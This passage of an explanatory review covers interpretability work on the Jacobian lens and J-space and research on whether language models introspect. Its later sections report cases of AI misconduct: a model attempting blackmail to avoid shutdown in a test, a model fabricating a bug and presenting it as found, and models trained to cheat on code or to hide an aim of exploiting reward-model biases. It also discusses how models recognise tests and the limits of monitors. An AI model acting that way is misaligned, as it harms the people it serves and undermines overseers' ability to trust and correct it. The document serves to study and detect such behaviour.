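| Prompt | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how many legs the animal has | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Describes a web in an attic | 0.6 | 0 |
| Asks for the animal's name | 0.9 | 0 |
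| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The direction looks like one for "eight" if we consider only the first prompt, because the model is about to say "eight" there. The average over all three prompts points to "spider" instead, because the direction tends to make the model say "spider" whenever there is an occasion to. However, an effect that occurs only in rare prompts almost disappears from the average. The small system described earlier outputs $b$ only when $t = 1$. If that happens in one prompt out of 1,000, the average effect of $b$ on the output is only 0.001.

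Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, an older method that fits a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate steps more often than the other two methods tested on all six sets of test prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, which is acceptable if the aim is to see the steps before the answer.

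### The J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a lens vector, the direction that belongs to one token. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, and some combination of them can produce any state at all. To define a narrower set, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few lens vectors at a time and no negative weights:

$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k.$$

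The J-space is the set of all points of this form, with $k$ usually no higher than 25. A state's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the state minus that component. For example, suppose the lens vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $k = 1$. The J-space then consists of two rays, and the state $(3,1)$ splits into the component $(3,0)$ and the remainder $(0,1)$. With $k = 2$, the whole state would lie in the J-space. So whether something is in the J-space depends on $k$, and the researchers admit that their choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary.

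Their main intervention exchanges one concept for another. They take the lens vectors of the two concepts as the columns of a matrix $V$, compute the state's coordinates $c = V^{+}h$, exchange the two numbers, and write the difference back:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ does the exchanging. If a state has coordinates 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was.

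### Report and reasoning

In the simplest test of report, the model had to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the category was sports, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model, it answered "Rugby".

The lens picks out vectors by their effect on words, so this result is roughly what one would expect from its definition. A second test is harder to explain that way. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the question. The model reported lightning when it had to name the thought, and the injection didn't make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

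The reasoning tests used prompts that require an unstated step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 per cent of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

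The swap could change the answer without affecting any reasoning if the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from it. Arithmetic gives further evidence. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout contained 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

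These results still don't show that the J-space is special, because some other part of the model's representation of a spider might have done just as well. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without the lens, for example by averaging the model's states after the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each one into its J-space component and its remainder and repeated the swaps:

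| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's top five when naming | Answer changed as predicted in two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its ordinary values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15 per cent in the second. In the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder had apparently worked through the J-space. This control answers much of the worry about swapping that parasite features raised, because it shows both that the swap works and which part of a concept the effect depends on.

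### Control on request

The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top entry in the readout was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote nothing about fruit or arithmetic.

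Much of this apparent control is priming. The concept reached the top of the readout almost as often when the prompt mentioned it without any instruction. It also did so about as often when the prompt said not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it. Prompts that called the concept irrelevant to the task are better evidence of control, because they suppressed it well below the level of a mention on every model.

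The researchers also tested whether instructions change anything besides the J-space. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, and ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the readout by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with its J-space component removed, moved by at most about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. The model could apparently call up the label without changing how it had encoded the text.

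When the model failed to keep out a concept it had been told not to think about, words beginning with "fail" and the word "damn" often appeared in the readout. In trials with 40 forbidden concepts, the "fail" words reached the top five in 93 per cent of cases and "damn" in 82 per cent. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of the model monitoring itself, but add that the prohibition alone could produce these words, even if the model had not registered a failure.

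### One representation, many uses

If the J-space works like a workspace, one representation should serve many tasks. The researchers prompted the model for different facts about France and, each time, swapped its representation of France for that of China. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this case as evidence that the different computations read from one shared representation.

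The full test gave much more mixed results. It covered 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions about each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 swaps (40 per cent), and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At ordinary strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries, which is strong evidence of reuse, but in none of 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the vectors for number words don't match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

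### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from giving the model the same information and changing only the task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

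"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including the two that the swap didn't affect. So an overseer who finds a concept in the readout can't conclude that the model is using that concept for the task at hand.

Conversely, a model can use information that enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters the current line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked which letter the count began with, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

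To see what the rest of the network can do unaided, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, over a narrower or wider band of layers. They spared any word that the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal would interfere with its reasoning more than with its output. These were the results on Sonnet 4.5:

| Little or no change, even with the widest band | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
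|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Judging sentiment | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summaries |
| Finding the odd one out | Translation |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher |

With the widest band removed, accuracy on two-step reasoning dropped almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps substituted for the J-space. On trivia, the model could still recognise a correct answer among several options but became much worse at producing one, which complicates Anthropic's statement that the J-space plays no part in recalling simple facts.

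The removal also changed how the model wrote about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but its writing became detached and mechanical. Disturbances of the same size elsewhere had little effect. The model's descriptions of another person's feelings changed in the same way, so the result is evidence about a way of writing and gives little reason to think that the model was reporting experiences of its own.

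Outside neuroscientists suggested a further experiment. The model read a sentence that hinted at a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. With the vector for "France" removed from the early part of the band, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the vector from the late part made "France" less likely under both instructions. The same lens vector can therefore have different functions at different depths.

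### Layers, capacity and connections

The researchers number layers by depth, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through the model. Before about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they contain words that persist from one position to the next and often differ from both the text and the coming output. After about layer 92, they mostly give the next token.

Since the lens produced these readouts, the early boundary might only show where the lens stops working. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without the lens. They mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the mixture in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the state shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model does seem to change at that depth,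 although earlier layers may contain accessible states that the lens fails to read.

At a typical position in the band, about 25 lens vectors are active above chance, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. These vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at a time across all layers of the band, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 animals in the family appeared after the first few words, including ones the model had not reached yet, because the vectors were collectively representing the category. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

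The J-space is also unusually well connected. The next layer's MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one position to another. Disabling this group, 1 per cent of the heads in the band, cut the rate at which the model reported injected thoughts from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. Disabling the group changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

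### Recognition of a test

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, fragments of "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout, followed by "threat" and "survival" when it reached the shutdown announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared early on, before the model wrote anything.

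They then removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and about two dozen similar tokens. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent), up from 0 of 180. Anthropic's pre-release experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had produced misbehaviour at a similar rate, although on different tests.

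In most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. The experiment compared runs with and without the removal, so it is unclear how much of the 7 per cent comes from removing that recognition in particular. Removing the same number of unrelated vectors in the same scenario would help rule out a more general disturbance, as would checking that the model could still recognise forgeries in other contexts.

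Reading such words by hand doesn't scale, so the team built a simple score from the words "fictional" and "simulation" and applied it to audits of Opus 4.6. The score agreed fairly well with another interpretability method, which had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. It ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85 per cent of the time. Because flagged positions are so rare, a monitor with that accuracy would still produce many false alarms. The score also dropped on all eleven sets of test prompts after they were rewritten to look more realistic, and the drop was statistically significant for eight.

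In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to find, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its approach, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add the bug. These words could have given an overseer a reason to examine the transcript. But they don't show what the model intended, because "fake" could appear either when a model is planning a forgery or when it suspects the task is fake.

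### Two models with planted aims

Researchers at Anthropic had previously trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. They trained it first on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it cheated. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but only partly removed the problem in programming. Gurnee and colleagues gave four versions of this model 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were common in the three versions with the cheating history and almost absent in a comparison model.

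The words already appeared after the model was trained on the invented documents, before it had practised any cheating, so text about cheats was enough to produce them. An auditor who found the words could conclude that something in the training had connected programming with deception, but not that the model had learned to deceive.

The second model was the one from the auditing game, which had a hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when it was asked what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word at the same positions. This is an impressive result for a method that takes so little compute, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to pick them out of a list made up largely of words such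 as "assistant" and "chat", and then work out why they mattered.

The team also ran a more realistic test, in which an AI investigator used lens readouts to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been processing in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator given written descriptions of the activations from a more compute-intensive method, and on the other two it did much worse. The answers counted as correct came from that second method, so the test measured agreement between the two methods more than accuracy.

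### Training on reflections that never happen

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training, in four steps:

1. They had Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks and cut each one off partway through.
2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about.
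3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training never rewarded or demonstrated better conduct in the tasks, and nobody asked the model to reflect during the evaluation. In 27 cases where an agent had fabricated a software bug and then had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score (1 is the worst) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more common in the readouts taken before the model replied.

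The researchers then removed the lens vectors for these words from both the original and the trained model, to see whether the improvement depended on them:

| Evaluation | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, the removal reversed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, as expected if the training had worked through the J-space. The second result is much weaker evidence for this. The trained model's score rose by 0.18, but the original model's also rose by 0.10, so some of the rise was unrelated to the training. The two models differed by 0.33 before the removal and 0.25 afterwards, so about three quarters of the benefit survived. The remaining benefit may depend on lens vectors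 that weren't on the researchers' list of words, or on changes that the lens can't detect.

Ordinary training also affects the J-space. In one test, a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller, apparently unaware that this was a dangerous overdose. "Unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readout while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's readout contained words about pain and the user's feelings. In another test, the researchers started the model's answer with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases.

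### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's states at points where that word would come next. The extension identified longer words far more reliably, but sometimes skipped straight to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

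A readout is also an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be on it without any sign of how the model relates them. Chalmers raised this problem about lists of active concepts such as "kill" and "humans". Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or content they have failed to understand.

They also can't yet say what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or predict whether a new task will need it, so they don't claim that every dangerous plan must pass through it. A clean readout therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that had thoroughly practised some form of misconduct might carry it out as automatically as it breaks lines at the right length.

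### What outside experts made of it

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the work before it came out, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the theory behind it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They are especially struck that the workspace emerged in training, although nobody had designed the model to have one. In their view, a machine would be conscious if it had both global availability (the ability to select a piece of information for flexible use) and self-monitoring. They see clear signs of global availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

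In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition in the model. Ignition is the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into the brain's workspace. In experiments on people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness produces either a large, sustained response or a small one that dies away. They now accept that the test with mixed country names shows an abrupt transition. They had also predicted that two tasks would compete for space. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, the concept and the arithmetic seldom appeared at the same token, and the arithmetic answer reached the top five in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95 per cent. Two plain concepts didn't interfere with each other. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model's capacity is limited, but that the limits may differ from those in people.

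They list other differences from the brain. The J-space has no neurons of its own, whereas they expect the brain to use specialised cells with long connections. A transformer has no activity that sustains itself between inputs. Claude also lacks a body and lasting memories of its conversations, so they doubt that it has a continuous sense of self. They also propose further tests. One is based on conditioning experiments, in which people generally need to be aware of a signal to learn that it predicts an event after a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

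Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They separate three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that some representations in the model are accessible. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects. The third is that the stream has the full structure that global workspace theory describes, including the specialised modules. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second.

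Butlin and colleagues' main reason for doubt is that the lens selects vectors with large effects on the output. Such vectors might be well connected even if each worked through its own mechanism. The special attention heads would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, but the published scores are averages, and the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues also think that if there is a real workspace, the J-space probably only partly matches it. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien", but a workspace might use one representation for all three. It might also have representations that no token names, such as one for a dog as the agent of an action. Counting active lens vectors would then give a poor estimate of the workspace's capacity.

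None of this settles whether Claude feels anything. Anthropic says its experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to dissolve once scientists understand in enough detail how conscious information is processed.

The third commentary, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic has also released its code and an online demonstration on open models, so other researchers can test the method on their own. The audits are harder for outsiders to repeat because they depend on the activations of Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't make public.

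## Whether models can report their own states

Someone has to run the Jacobian lens on a model's activations and interpret the words it lists. Asking the model would be easier. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) imagines a user asking a medical model why it diagnosed acid reflux. If the model had merely gone along with a diagnosis the user suggested, against the clinical evidence, it should say so in its explanation. A doctor could then learn about the fault in an ordinary chat, without access to the activations.

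MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, justified its advice by showing the rules it had applied. A language model has no explicit rules to show, as Barez and colleagues point out, so its explanation of a diagnosis may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached that diagnosis.

### The privileged access hypothesis

Barez and colleagues use "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model, with suitable prompting or training, can access internal variables and intermediate computations that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. This would give it an advantage over others who interpret its behaviour. "Privileged access" is a term from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which you feel directly but other people must infer from your expression, words or physiological measurements.

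A model's correct report about its own state isn't enough to establish privileged access to that state. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan found that a language model could write a sentence and then identify its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But a different model could work out the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence, so the first model probably relied on clues in the text that anyone could have used.

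The model therefore has to do better than an outside observer, and the result depends on what the observer is allowed to use. Belinda Li gives the observer the same resources as the model for training and answering, along with the model's inputs and outputs. Siyuan Song and colleagues set a stricter condition by requiring the model to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses this condition in its tests.

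An overseer can also read the activations. If the two-bit system learned to report its unused bit, it would have privileged access relative to someone who studies only its behaviour, but the overseer could get the same information from a linear probe.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the model had not yet answered, and didn't let it reason in writing. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Finally, they tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training:

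| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't come from one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without any questions about its own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

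*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training may give each of two models an advantage at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. In a related experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

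Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own output by simulating it. To find the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, because a long text is too much to simulate before answering. Simulation also limits how useful the ability is, since an observer who can run the model on the prompt can read the second character directly. Belinda Li defines privileged access so that such simulation doesn't count.

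The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", the question closest to the acid reflux example. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report the reasons behind their choices. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as flats and holidays for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, but the models saw only example choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, their reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights.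 Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 on new kinds of choice.

Reports like these could help a hospital whose model gave too much weight to insurance status. But the model may base them on facts about its preferences that it stored during training, and not on observing a decision as it makes it. The overseer could also use a large sample of the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each factor, as the researchers did.

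### Thoughts that researchers inject

A model's report about its internal state is hard to judge when nobody knows what that state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore put known states into Claude models. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations. He had told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

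Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but they detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey considers a report introspective if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- The influence runs inside the model, so the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own text.
- The model has internally registered a fact about its state before or while reporting it.

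To explain the last condition, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without noticing anything about its state. Asking whether it notices an unusual thought makes this less likely, because the injected concept doesn't by itself make the model say "yes". In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from what it had written. Lindsey didn't show directly that the model registered its state internally, and he warns that other details in the reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

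In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong. The model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, but it also claimed an intention that a researcher had planted.

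Later work found similar but more limited abilities in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something has happened but don't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 named most of the concepts in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, so this limitation may not hold for every model or every way of choosing vectors.

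Injections can also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To avoid this problem, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which of nine sentences they had altered internally. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the position where the model would answer. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from different stages of training, which made it possible to compare the two over time:

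| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could read the location long before the model learned to report it. The probe reached 37.2 per cent even before training, because the architecture itself carries traces of the disturbance to later tokens. Injecting the vector after layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the released model's accuracy from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent. Reporting the location of a large disturbance that a linear probe can easily find is therefore only weak evidence that a model could report subtler states.

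### Reports that the input can explain

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states that the input would not reveal, and it must come from a state that represents something about another state. They argue that two well-known kinds of experiment don't show that both conditions are met.

In the first kind, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and check whether the model can learn to predict them from examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used this method to test whether models could monitor how dominant each of two answers was. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before the model's layers processed them. The probes did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons, with accuracies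 of 0.50 to 0.57 against 0.42 to 0.54. The probes had an advantage, with up to 450 training examples to the models' 30. Even so, the labels are partly predictable without knowing what went on inside the model, and the models may have relied on something as simple as how common each name is.

Li Ji-An and colleagues had run a similar experiment with labels based on directions in the activations. Singh and colleagues instead used a direction that had no connection to the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This suggests that the models had relied on meaning. The result is weaker evidence that they lack access to their states, because a model might have access to the states it uses without being able to report an arbitrary combination of activations, just as a person can report hunger but not the average firing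 rate of a random set of neurons.

The second kind of experiment is Lindsey's. Singh and colleagues agree that a model can't read an injected vector from its input, but they note that every injection also made the model's state unusual. To separate injection from unusualness, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had matched Claude's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections. But when the models could choose only between "injected" and "nothing", they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. With "altered by the prompt" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "injected", and Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

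Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude from outside Anthropic. Their result also doesn't show that the open models lack introspection. A person can notice a strange thought without knowing where it came from, and they accept that a model could do the same. They conclude only that detecting injections isn't sufficient evidence of introspection.

Even a model that passed the harder test might not meet their second condition. Suppose a model reports an injection whenever an activation vector is longer than some threshold. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the state, although nothing in the model represents the state as a state. Such a detector could be useful to an overseer, but it would miss injections that left the vector below the threshold and raise false alarms when ordinary inputs pushed it above. Singh and colleagues would therefore look for a signal that responds to many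 kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as becoming more cautious.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) concludes that models process information about their internal states and regulate whether they express it before they answer. This is some evidence against a simple reflex, although such a process could still be responding to a cue like the vector's length.

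### Verbalisers and their critics

Another approach is to train a verbaliser, a language model that takes activations from a target model and describes them or answers questions about them. The simplest method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation from the target into a new prompt, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did. It needs no training if the verbaliser and the target are the same model.

LatentQA instead trains the verbaliser to answer questions about all the activations in one of the target's layers. Activation Oracles, from Adam Karvonen and colleagues, also answer questions about activations and serve as general-purpose explainers. Barez and colleagues list several successors from 2026. Most verbalisers start as copies of the target, which usually works better than starting from another model.

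A verbaliser can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the target. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, reran tests from earlier studies, which asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared the verbalisers with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the target's input text. These were the average scores over six categories, where 1 is perfect:

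| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The LatentQA verbaliser did better than the text-only model on a few categories, including athletes' positions, but on average the activations gave no advantage. If the target model's input is "United States" and the verbaliser answers "dollar", it may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

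To test this possibility, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstructed text to a model that never saw the activations. When it used all the activations from a layer, this two-step method matched the verbaliser's accuracy. They also tested whether verbalisers could report knowledge that came from the target model and not from the input, such as which country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalisers often answered from their own knowledge instead of the target's.

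A fair test therefore needs a fact that the target model has learned but that is in neither the input nor the verbaliser. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained not to reveal certain facts meet this requirement, because researchers can use a verbaliser that never had that training. Tests should also include a baseline that reads only text. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents predicted how a model would behave in changed circumstances. The agents did no better with tools that read activations, including Activation Oracles, than with transcripts alone.

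### Whether a shared representation counts as privileged access

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations by predicting the results of interpretability experiments, such as what a feature represents or which internal states cause an output. According to Li's summary, models explained themselves better than other models explained them for all three types of explanation the researchers tested, and the advantage was largest when there was little training data.

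Singh and colleagues think this advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own representations, whereas a second model first has to learn how those representations correspond to its own. This can take a lot of data, because even a linear translation between two models that use vectors of 5,120 numbers has about 26 million coefficients. The researchers therefore don't regard the advantage as evidence of a special ability to introspect.

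Belinda Li had made the same point about translation several months earlier and used it as a reason to expect privileged access in many other tasks. She defines privileged access as an advantage at equal resources, so needing less training data counts. She also leaves out Lindsey's requirement that the model register facts about its own state, because she sees no immediate practical benefit for interpretability in including it.

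The two sides largely agree about the cause and disagree about whether to call it introspection. An explanation that is more accurate and needs less data is valuable to an overseer whether or not it counts as introspection. Whether the model's advantage over an outside model lasts matters more. If the advantage exists only because the outside model has to learn to translate the activations, it should shrink as the outside model gets more data. The advantage is large when there is little data, which fits this prediction. GPT-4o's failure to catch up with Llama doesn't refute it, because GPT-4o had only Llama's behaviour to learn from and no activations to translate.

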